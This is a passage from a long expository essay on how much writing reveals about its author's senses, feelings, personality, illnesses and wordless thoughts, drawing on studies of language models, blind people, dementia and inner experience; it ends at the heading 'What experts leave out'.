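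However, the models in each pair differed in much more than their exposure to pictures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, isolated the effect of pictures better by comparing vision models with the text-only models they were built on. They asked questions such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and which fruit has the roughest skin. Four such vision models scored on average only 2.3 percentage points higher than the text-only ones. The best model tested got 69% right, against 86% for people. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4 on Xu and colleagues' ratings. Pictures may therefore have contributed less to GPT-4's lead than the 70% figure suggests.

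### When nobody asks about the senses

All these tests asked directly about perception. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also looked at what models write when they can choose what to mention. They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instructions from an earlier experiment in which people listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four kinds (sensations and movements, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations) and compared how often each kind came up for each word.

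No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the highest correlation between a model and people was 0.33, compared with 0.91 between people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were no closer to people. Models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so random variation in the answers does not fully explain the gap.

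The gap shrank when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models for ratings. People had scored 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including colour, taste, movement and emotion. The best model's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models had learned much about sensation and emotion that they left out of their lists. The omission may have more to do with how developers train chatbots than with what text contains. The researchers asked what came to mind, and a model trained to answer as an assistant won't necessarily predict what a person would have written.

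Some of the sensory information may have been inside the models even where their ratings were poor. Two small Gemma models rated sensory qualities much less accurately than people do, but Chlapanis and colleagues found patterns in the models' activations that tracked the human ratings. For most qualities, the best-matching pattern correlated with those ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, though these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many patterns.

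A prompt can bring out more of what a language model has learned about how things look. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had Qwen3, a model trained only on text, continue picture captions. They then compared the captions it represented as most alike with the pictures an image network represented as most alike. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice with an omelette, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When prompted to "see" the caption, the model described the rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest neighbours became other plates of food.

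Across 1,024 captions, the instruction to see increased the match with the image network. For captions of sounds, an instruction to hear increased the match with a network trained on recordings. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the match, so the details had to suit the scene. Wang and colleagues also asked a Qwen3 model yes-or-no questions about pictures, giving it only the captions. Telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score only slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%.

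### Smell

Smell is a harder test, because people seldom describe it in detail and scientists cannot fully predict it from a molecule's structure. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 1,010 questions in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 64.4%. The best models correctly judged whether a molecule has a smell 92% of the time, and which of two molecules smells more pleasant about 75% of the time. No model scored above 35% on questions about how alike two mixtures smell, which had four answer choices.

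Every model did better when given a compound's name than when given a written code for its structure, by about seven percentage points on average. Makri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely mostly on associations with the names. The models seemed to judge the similarity of two mixtures by how many molecules they shared. They were right about 85% of the time when two similar-smelling mixtures shared many molecules, and almost never when they shared few. Many people have written about the smell of spearmint, but hardly anyone has described an arbitrary blend of ten molecules, so the models may have had little text about mixtures to learn from.

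Other languages may contain information about smell that English lacks. In one task, models had to choose every suitable description of a molecule from a long list. Researchers translated the task into 21 languages, and DeepSeek's answers were more accurate when combined across all the languages than when combined within any one group of related languages. Some of that improvement probably came from combining more answers.

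### What people born blind know

People blind from birth are the nearest human comparison, since they depend on other people's words for what they know about colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 blind people and two groups of sighted people tasks about how animals look. Yang and colleagues report in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. They also report that the blind group had significant difficulty sorting animals by colour.

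A researcher quoted in Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019) said that blind people "infer animal appearance from linguistic communication". Somebody who hears that a heron is a wading bird can infer that it has feathers and long legs, but not that it is grey. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argue that what sighted people say does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. One likely reason is that speakers leave out what their listeners already know and mention exceptions, such as a black sheep. A listener who only counted phrases might conclude that most sheep are black. Anyone who tried to map colours by only counting phrases in real text could be misled in the same way.

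Blind people seem to understand colour in general much better than they know the colours of particular animals. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes a later study by Bedny's group, which found that blind and sighted adults share an understanding of colour. This counts against early empiricist philosophers, who thought that such understanding required sight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes another experiment, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. The models in the grounding-gap study behaved somewhat similarly. They could rate sensory qualities but made little use of this information when they weren't asked for it.

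The differences between blind and sighted people are largest for living things. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups' similarity judgements differed more for pairs of birds, such as a crow and a dove, than for pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants conveyed words using only gestures. For "banana", both blind and sighted people might mime peeling one, but sighted people were more likely to then mime eating it or trace its shape.

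Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models. A blind person can learn about size and texture by touch, which a model trained only on text cannot do. But a model is trained on far more language than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so that text may contain an animal's colour even if a blind person doesn't know it.

### One perception on one occasion

A reader who knows exactly how colours are related still doesn't know which colour a writer was looking at. Marjieh and colleagues' naming task used 330 colour samples and 15 names. If every sample is equally likely, a reader starts with log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits, of uncertainty. A name can remove at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, which leaves at least about 4.5 bits. Even a perfect reader would therefore pick the right sample at most 15 times in 330, or about 5% of the time.

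Longer descriptions narrow the choice, but the estimated ceiling in the colour-chip game described earlier was only 70%, even with near misses counted as correct. A writer could specify a colour exactly with a hex code, but diarists and novelists don't. Reading more of the same writer doesn't make up for a vague description unless the writer returns to that particular sight. Wang and colleagues' model could fill in what nasi goreng usually looks like, but not whether the omelette in the photograph was burnt.

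Smells are probably no easier to recover from words. Makri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Sniff AI, in which people described a scent in their own words and an AI system tried to identify it. The system succeeded 27.5% of the time. It was biased towards certain scents, such as lemon and peppermint, and regularly failed on others, such as rosemary. A better system might have identified more scents from the same descriptions.

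### What it felt like

Suppose somebody's sensations have been swapped since birth, so that grass gives them the sensation other people get from blood, and lemons give them the one other people get from the sky. They would still have learned to call grass green and lemons yellow. On the earlier square map, this swap exchanges red with green and yellow with blue, which turns the square halfway round and leaves every distance the same. If those distances were all there was to colour, this person would write exactly what everyone else writes. Anderson's argument about mental images works the same way, with a reversible change of format instead of a swap of sensations.

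Real colours are less symmetrical than the square. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person with those two sensations swapped should find vivid blue closer to white than to black, and would presumably say so. Other differences in perception show up in what people say. Coriander leaves taste of soap to some people but not others, and a reader can easily tell from people's complaints which group they belong to.

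A difference in how things feel can therefore show up in text only if it changes which things seem alike or how people react to them. Some philosophers think every such difference must change one or the other, because they think a sensation consists entirely of its relations to other sensations and its effects. If they are right, a reader who recovered all of those relations and effects would have missed nothing about the sensation.

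Human readers can also draw on their own senses. Collingwood thought nobody would ever know how the flowers in Epicurus's garden smelt. If a text showed that Epicurus grew roses, a reader could smell one. But the smell would come from the rose rather than the text, and it would match what Epicurus smelt only if the reader's nose and the rose were sufficiently like his.

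## Which feelings, traits and illnesses can be read from a person's writing?

Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so most tests of whether words reveal feelings compare the words with self-reports. For example, a phone prompts people several times a day to rate how happy or upset they are, and researchers check whether what those people wrote or said around that time predicts the ratings.

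### Counting emotion words

For years, psychologists usually looked for signs of a writer's feelings, traits or illnesses by counting words from a list. One program for this, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to categories such as positive emotion, anger and sadness. Researchers have used it on tweets to study how moods change over the day, and on journals to study how long distress lasts after a traumatic event. The researchers assumed that people use more negative words when they feel worse.

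*The Language of Well-Being* (Sun et al., 2020) tested this assumption on everyday speech. For a week, 185 students carried a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes. Four times a day, they reported how they had felt during a particular hour. The researchers matched 1,579 of these reports with transcripts of what the student had said in the surrounding three hours, about 177 words on average. None of LIWC's emotion categories was significantly related to how positive or negative the students said they had felt.

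To check whether the students' speech carried signs of their feelings and whether their self-reports were accurate, other assistants listened to the recordings and rated how each student seemed to feel. Their ratings correlated with the students' own, with standardised effects of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The recordings therefore carried information about feelings. But the listeners could hear laughter and tone of voice, so their success doesn't show that the words alone were enough.

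Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, compared the Facebook posts of 311 people with their reports of how they felt through the day. Counts of emotion words neither predicted the reports nor were predicted by them. But when human judges rated how emotional the same posts were, their ratings consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about the writers' feelings that the word counts missed.

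Counting emotion words fails partly because words have several uses. LIWC treats "great" as positive even in "a great disaster". Sun and colleagues cite an earlier check in which three people read 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words in context and judged that about 30% did not convey the intended emotion. People also reveal feelings without naming them. The students reported feeling better when they used more words about other people, and worse when they talked about maths. How much they talked indicated positive feeling better than any category of emotion words did.

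Collecting more data does not fix a poor measure of feelings. In simulations, Kross and colleagues found that word counts became significantly related to feelings as the number of observations grew, but in three of six models the relationship ran in the wrong direction. A reader can combine weak evidence from many words only if they know how the words depend on the feeling.

### Human readers and language models

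Language models consider context, so they should not mistake "a great disaster" for good news. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people. These people marked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five language models and two groups of human readers did the same. Readers in one group shared the writer's age group, gender and race, while those in the other differed on at least two of these.

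The study scored each kind of reader by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the emotions a reader named that the author had also marked. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the reader found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high, so a reader can't score well by choosing every emotion or only the most obvious one. Li and colleagues calculated the scores separately for each emotion and then averaged them.

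| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models performed better because they found more of the writers' emotions. When they named an emotion, they were right no more often than people who resembled the writer. The models date from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so current ones may do better.

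These scores are weaker evidence about hidden feelings than they seem. Only 44% of the posts were text alone, and the rest included images. The writers marked what their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and some of the posts were up to a year old. The choice of labels also affects the scores. Every kind of reader did badly on "realization" and "relief", and a writer who labelled the same post again a month later might choose differently. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to call a feeling that both writer and reader recognise.

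Rating feelings on a scale avoids most of the trouble with naming them. Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how calm or worked up the person is). El-Tawil, Sampath and Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tried to predict both from 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own feelings immediately after speaking. One model used the sound recordings and the others used transcripts.

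El-Tawil and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together. Models given the transcripts scored between 0.27 and 0.34 for valence, but no higher than 0.13 for arousal. The sound model did no better on arousal. Human observers' ratings of the same monologues, averaged over each monologue, agreed with the speakers' own ratings at 0.35 for valence and not at all for arousal. The models therefore recovered about as much of the speakers' reported feelings as people did.

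Valence and arousal were easier to predict in a set of acted conversations. Actors try to make feelings visible, and these speakers had rated their own feelings after watching the recordings, much as an audience would. A system that does well on acted speech may therefore do much worse on ordinary speech.

The monologues also differed in how much the subject mattered to the speaker, which the researchers had a language model score from 1 to 5. Where the score was 5, the same model's predictions of valence reached 0.8. At 4 they reached 0.49, and at 1 or 2 they were close to zero. A plausible explanation is that people reveal more when describing a divorce than when describing a bus route. But because one model did both jobs, it may have given high scores to the monologues that were easiest for it to interpret. The researchers checked a tenth of its scores, and only for obvious errors.

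### When people set out to record how they feel

Feelings are easier to read from text when the writer intends to describe them, as diarists often do. In one recent test, US service industry workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" with a short essay or a list of words, and rated their own valence and arousal. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a competition to predict those ratings. The system gave GPT-5 examples of rated texts and asked it to rate new ones. Its predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

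A rule of thumb helps in reading such figures. If two scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, then someone who knows only which half of the range one score falls in can guess the half for the other with a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.67 this is about 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5 could usually tell good days from bad ones, but it was often wrong. Its correlations on essays alone were 0.69 and 0.50, so its success did not depend on the lists of feeling words.

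Some of the system's mistakes came from differences in how people use words. One participant wrote "Happy, Respected, Hopeful, Energy, Active" and rated their valence at the middle of the scale. A version of the system given only other people's examples predicted the maximum, while a version given this person's earlier entries predicted the rating correctly. Across all participants, information about the writer's habits improved the predictions only slightly, though the final system's strong result on arousal came largely from writers whose earlier entries it had been given.

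The competition also asked for forecasts of how each person's ratings would change by the next entry, and the text helped little. A simple formula that used only the person's latest rating did better than one that added a numerical summary of the text. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best forecasts without using the text. A rating near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so the latest rating is a good guide to the likely direction of change. Dinh (2026), in *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, tried Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 without training them for the task. They did worse than systems built for it, mainly because the changes they predicted were far too small. The main test of these forecasts had only 46 cases, so small differences between systems mean little. It is also unsurprising that the text helped so little, since something may happen before the next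 entry that the writer doesn't yet know about.

The word-counting program LIWC found nothing in the students' conversations, but counting words can work on the right kind of writing. In *The words of our inner worlds*, Strid, Tuominen and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain and Australia to let their minds wander for ten minutes every evening and then write down everything that had gone through their minds, without censoring it. The participants also wrote down their dreams in the mornings, and rated how positive and negative each experience had been. LIWC scores for 1,496 mind-wandering reports and 1,781 dream reports were related to these ratings, both between people and between reports by the same person. With so many reports, even a weak link would be statistically significant, so this does not make LIWC an accurate guide to any single report.

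The main difference is probably what the participants were trying to do. Students ordering lunch were not describing their state of mind, but their voices could reveal it even when their words did not. People writing private reports for a study of inner experience could show their feelings only in words, and had been told to hold nothing back. How much a feeling shows in text therefore depends on the occasion for writing as well as on the feeling. This evidence suggests that Kafka's diary should be a better guide to his moods than his office correspondence.

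### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). They measure these traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements describe them.

Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker (2020), in *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being*, tested whether the variety of people's emotion words is related to their personality. "Sad, sad, sad" counts as one negative emotion word, and "sad, lonely, ashamed" counts as three. In stream-of-consciousness essays by 1,567 students, those who used a wider variety of negative emotion words tended to have higher neuroticism (a correlation of 0.17), more symptoms of depression (0.11) and a worse mood just before writing (0.19). By the rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.17 would correctly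 predict whether a student is in the upper or lower half for neuroticism about 55% of the time.

Traits and moods are also hard to separate in the essays. Students who used a wider range of words for sadness became sadder while writing, but not more worried or angry. Those who used more words for fear became more worried, but not sadder. The changes were small, and the study could not show whether using the words strengthened the feeling or the feeling was already growing and led students to use them. If writing about a feeling strengthens it, writing a text can partly cause the mood that a reader finds in it.

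Language models recover more about a writer than vocabulary counts do. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five traits from Facebook posts. Their scores correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33, and openness and extraversion were the easiest traits to predict. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews experiments in which the correlations range from zero to about 0.5. In one, they averaged about 0.45 when the setting was designed to assess personality and were lowest when the model acted as an assistant. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found that most methods' predictions from transcripts of real interviews agreed poorly with questionnaire scores.

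The most favourable results come from people who talked or wrote freely about their own lives. *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in March 2026, had chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude score the Big Five traits from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The chatbots' scores matched participants' own ratings about as closely as friends' or relatives' ratings had in earlier studies, or more closely. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, which is harder to explain as agreement about how to fill in a questionnaire. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* points out that the study did not ask participants' own friends and families to rate them, so it did not compare the chatbots with them directly.

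Better methods can still extract more from the same words. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* scored one large set of written answers in several ways. Models fine-tuned for the task agreed best with self-reports, and models used without fine-tuning agreed worst. Published figures therefore vary with the scoring method as well as the writing, and a low figure from a model that wasn't fine-tuned doesn't show how much a text could reveal.

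### Depression and dementia

Researchers can check for illness using medical records instead of self-report. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt et al., 2018) studied 683 patients at an American hospital who agreed to share their Facebook posts. Of these, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. Using only posts written before that diagnosis was first recorded, a statistical model gave a randomly chosen depressed patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the diagnosis 69% of the time. When the model used only posts from the six months before the diagnosis, the figure was 72%. The researchers compared this with the accuracy of screening questionnaires.

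That is too inaccurate to diagnose individuals. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 30% of healthy people would catch about 57% of depressed people. If one person in ten is depressed, the model would flag 57 depressed people and 270 others out of every 1,000. The posts do contain evidence of depression, but being flagged would raise a person's chance of being depressed only from 10% to about 17%.

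Strid and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and recent negative feelings into a single score, and found that people with higher scores used slightly more words for anxiety, anger and sadness in their mind-wandering reports. An increase of one standard deviation in the score would raise the share of negative emotion words in a report from, say, 1% to about 1.3%, which is less than one extra word in a report of average length. In dream reports, only the link with anxiety words looked reliable, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out reports of fewer than 25 words.

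Writing can show signs of dementia long before anyone diagnoses it. The best-known evidence comes from the Nun Study, which followed several hundred American Catholic sisters into old age. Snowdon and colleagues (1996) measured idea density, the number of separate ideas per ten words, in autobiographies that 93 of the sisters had written at an average age of 22. "The tired grey dog slept badly" contains four ideas in six words (the dog slept, it was tired, it was grey, and it slept badly). About 58 years later, the sisters whose early writing had low idea density did worse on tests of memory and thinking. By then 14 of the 93 had died, and their brains showed Alzheimer's disease in all of those with low idea density and none of those with high.

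The result comes from only fourteen brains, but it is striking because it didn't depend on asking the sisters how they felt. It is less clear what it shows about their minds at 22. The disease might have begun so early that it already affected their writing, or idea density might reflect an ability or education that later protects the brain or helps it cope with damage for longer. Both explanations fit the autobiographies equally well, so the text can help predict the illness without showing which process connects the two.

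The novelist Iris Murdoch's later writing can be compared with her own earlier work. Doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease soon after her last novel, *Jackson's Dilemma*, came out in 1995, and a post-mortem confirmed it. Garrard and colleagues (2005) compared the book with her first novel and with *The Sea, The Sea*, from the middle of her career. The last novel's grammar and overall structure had changed little, but it used a narrower range of words, and more common ones.

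A novelist may choose plainer words for artistic reasons, and researchers who already know about a diagnosis may find signs of it wherever they look. Le and colleagues (2011) studied many more books and added P. D. James, who stayed healthy into old age, for comparison. Their results supported the idea that dementia shows in a writer's work over time. They also found that Murdoch's vocabulary and grammar had been relatively poor in her late forties and fifties, well before her last novels. They took this as an early warning of dementia, but a reader at the time would have had no good way to tell it from a change of style.

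### Simulating a particular person

If a text reveals enough about someone, a language model that has read it should be able to answer questions as that person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on social attitudes.

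The simulations matched the participants' survey answers about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, which the study reports as its main result. This is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency, but the result needs a baseline. Simulations that knew only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale. Much of the 85% therefore came from knowing facts of this kind, and the interview added about 14 points.

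A simulation can also look accurate without using any information about the individual. If 70% of people answer "yes" to a question, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time, but it can't tell any two people apart. A correlation across people tests whether a model can distinguish them. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built simulations from long sets of survey answers and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. Detailed information about each person improved the simulations' predictions of who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve their predictions of exact answers.

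The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. The interviews covered opinions and life history, and much of the General Social Survey is about opinions, so some of the answers were close to things the participant had already said. The newer studies included experiments on subjects the earlier questions had not covered. A large amount of text from a person helps most when it deals with the subject in question.

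### Whether duration explains the pattern

Correlations with self-report do not show that traits are easier to recover from writing than moods, even though they should be, because weak traces of a trait add up over more text.

| Target | Evidence | Correlation | Chance of picking the right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current valence | Answers to "How are you feeling?" | 0.67 | 73% |
| Current arousal | The same answers | 0.55 | 69% |
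| Mood before writing | Negative emotion vocabulary | 0.19 | 56% |
| Neuroticism | The same vocabulary | 0.17 | 55% |
| Big Five traits | Facebook posts | 0.29 to 0.33 | 59% to 61% |
| Big Five traits | Setting designed to assess personality | about 0.45 | 65% |

The highest figures are for momentary states, but the comparison is uneven. The essays answered a question about feelings, while the Facebook posts did not answer one about personality. The competition's correlations also combine differences between people with changes in the same person. The students' essays allow a fairer comparison because the same measure was applied to the same texts, and it was related to mood about as strongly as to neuroticism.

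Sun and colleagues tested the effect of duration more directly by averaging each student's speech and feelings over the whole recording period, which gave them about 2,500 words per person instead of 177 per report. Emotion words still showed no significant relationship with how the students felt. The listeners did worse than before. For positive emotion, their ratings had correlated at 0.37 with changes in a student's feelings over time, but the correlation across different students' averages was only 0.13.

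One reason is that people differ in how they normally speak, just as they differ in how often they use "I". A cheerful student with a flat voice may sound gloomier all week than a miserable one who jokes, but a listener who follows one student from hour to hour can notice when the flat voice brightens. Comparing students was also harder because each had a different set of listeners, and some listeners may have given higher ratings than others.

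A longer record of someone's writing also helps only if the feature being measured is stable. Vine and colleagues found that students' negative emotion vocabulary in one essay correlated with their vocabulary in another at only 0.18. A measure this unstable can't correlate with any fixed trait at more than about √0.18, or 0.42. Averaging over many essays should raise that limit. Yet when the researchers split each of more than 35,000 blogs in half, the two halves correlated at only 0.27, although many of the bloggers had written for several years.

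A long record is therefore most useful for comparing a writer with their earlier self, as with Murdoch's novels. Otherwise, how much a text reveals seems to depend more on why it was written than on how long the writer's state lasts. A few lines by someone trying to describe a bad day can reveal more about their mood than a year of posts reveals about their temperament.

### How far to trust what people say about themselves

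Nearly all these figures are measured against people's own ratings, which contain random error, so even a perfect reader of feelings would not agree with them completely. If a proportion ρ of the variation in the ratings is real and the rest is noise, a perfect reader's correlation with the ratings would be √ρ. Sun and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.84 for changes in positive emotion. That puts the ceiling at about 0.92, so random error of this size can't explain correlations near zero.

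Systematic error is harder to deal with. People may describe themselves as they would like to be, or may fail to notice that they are angry. Such errors can also make a reader seem more accurate than he or she is. Suppose a waiter feels wretched but wants to seem cheerful. He writes that he had a lovely shift and gives himself a high rating. If GPT-5 also gives him a high rating, its answer is scored as correct. The correlation of 0.67 measures how well the model recovers what people report, which is the same as how well it recovers their feelings only if the reports are honest and accurate.

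When two measures disagree, a third can help show which is wrong. In Sun and colleagues' study, the students' reports did not match the word counts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of feeling. The listeners, who had not seen the reports, agreed with them far better than with the word counts, where the strongest link in the expected direction was only 0.09. The mismatch therefore probably came mostly from the word counts. This isn't conclusive, because a student who puts on a cheerful act may deceive both the listeners and himself.

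Other measures of emotion, such as heart rate and behaviour, often agree only weakly with what people say they feel. Sun and colleagues therefore allow that emotion words might reflect some part of an emotion that the person isn't aware of. If so, a text could accurately indicate a feeling that its author misreports. But researchers would need evidence besides the text and the self-report to show this. Otherwise, the same argument would excuse any measure that failed to match self-reports.

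People who know the writer well can supply some of that evidence for traits. They notice things the writer may overlook, such as how often he or she interrupts, but they know less about the writer's private worries. Illness gives the firmest standard, though how firm depends on the illness. A diagnosis of depression rests largely on what patients tell their doctors, and it misses people who never see a doctor. Pathologists found the plaques and tangles in the sisters' brains without relying on what the sisters had said about themselves.

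## Can unspoken thoughts and know-how be recovered?

When people rate their mood on a scale, researchers can compare the ratings with what those people write. Much thinking is never reported this way. People picture things, grasp what to do next without saying it to themselves, and use skills they couldn't explain. If text could reveal only thoughts that were once in words, readers couldn't recover any of this. It therefore matters how much thinking is in words.

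### Sampling inner experience

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed Descriptive Experience Sampling to find out whether unspoken thoughts can be recovered. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random during their day, and at each beep they note what was in their mind just before it. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, they collect about six moments over about three hours and discuss them with investigators within a day. The investigators first ask what, if anything, was present in the participant's experience at the beep, then ask further questions only to clarify the answer. They then write a description of each moment. Participants go through this cycle on 4 to 10 days and get better at it with practice.

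In *The phenomena of inner experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used the method to describe ten moments from each of 30 people. Five kinds of experience were common: inner speech, mental images, feelings, attention to a sensation, and what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. Each occurred in roughly a quarter of the moments, and one moment could include several.

Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe unsymbolized thinking as experiencing a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. In one of their examples, a woman was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck. She knew exactly what she was wondering, but she wasn't saying it to herself or picturing either vehicle.

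*Inner Speech*, a review, describes an earlier experiment by other researchers in which students filled in a short questionnaire whenever a beeper sounded. The students reported an interior monologue in about three-quarters of samples, compared with 20–25% for Hurlburt's method. Hurlburt and his colleagues think their figure is more accurate because they train people to describe one moment and not generalize about how they usually think.

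Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl dispute this in *Comparing incomparables* (2024). They point out that the method relies on what people remember up to a day later, and on interviewers who guide those memories and then interpret them. Open questions can also miss things. In one experiment, people who had watched videos of car accidents rarely mentioned that the road was dry, but were almost always right when asked directly whether it was wet. A participant may likewise have been talking to himself without thinking it worth mentioning.

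Brinthaupt and colleagues also reject a 2022 comparison by Hurlburt and colleagues, who concluded that questionnaires exaggerate inner speech. One of the questionnaires asked how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. Brinthaupt and colleagues compare this to asking how often people carry umbrellas when it rains, which is a poor guide to how often they carry them in general. The samples were also small. With 12 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.57 and 0.57.

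On a second questionnaire, people's average estimates of how much of their experience took each of the five forms ranged from 35% to 69%. These estimates don't have to add up to 100%, since someone can picture a friend, feel annoyed with him and talk to herself about him all at once. Brinthaupt and colleagues' further objection, that the estimates don't add up to 100%, is therefore weaker.

Memory errors are a particular problem for measuring unsymbolized thinking, because a person who remembers the gist of a thought but has forgotten its words would report a thought without words. Its true share may therefore be lower than a quarter. But even the students who reported the most inner speech had none in about one moment in four. Depending on which method is right, between a quarter and four-fifths of waking moments contain no inner speech.

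A wordless thought can be put into words. The investigators described the woman's thought about the truck in a sentence, and she could have done the same in a letter. But the letter would not show what form the thought took, because she might write "I wondered whether he'd bring the truck" whether she had said those words in her head, pictured the truck, or done neither.

### Whether thought needs language

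Brain research offers evidence that doesn't depend on people's memories of their thoughts. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a "language network", a group of areas usually in the left half of the brain. Whether people are taking language in or producing it, this network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and more strongly to words than to made-up ones such as "blunker". It doesn't respond when they do mathematics or work out what somebody else believes, which engage other networks.

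A scan can show that a brain area has little activity during a task, but injuries are better evidence of whether the area is necessary for it. Fedorenko and colleagues cite cases of severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, in which people who could barely use words or grammar could still solve mathematical problems, reason logically, make plans and understand what others were thinking. They conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

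Lupyan and colleagues, who think vocabulary gives people ready-made abstractions, cite different findings. In some studies, people with aphasia did worse than others on nonverbal reasoning tests and had trouble attending to a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Interfering with language makes it harder for healthy people to learn rules. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle to understand other people's beliefs, although adults who lose language after a stroke mostly don't. This suggests that language helps people develop this ability but isn't needed once they have it. Lupyan and colleagues argue that language becomes a separate system in the brain as people get better at it, so the separation in adults doesn't show that their thinking developed independently of language.

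The findings on aphasia can be reconciled. A person who reasons well with almost no language shows that reasoning doesn't require it. A group of patients may still do worse on average, either because language helps without being essential or because their strokes also damaged other parts of the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their strongest claim to mature brains, and call the evidence on whether language helps thinking or its development complex and controversial. Lupyan and colleagues say their evidence doesn't imply that people think in language.

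If both sides are right that adults do much of their thinking in a form other than language, then writing is partly a translation. The reader can still get the content. For example, a mathematician can write out every line of a calculation done without the language network. But if language is mainly a tool for communication, writers will tend to leave out what they expect readers to work out. They will also leave out anything they don't realize they know.

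### What experts leave out

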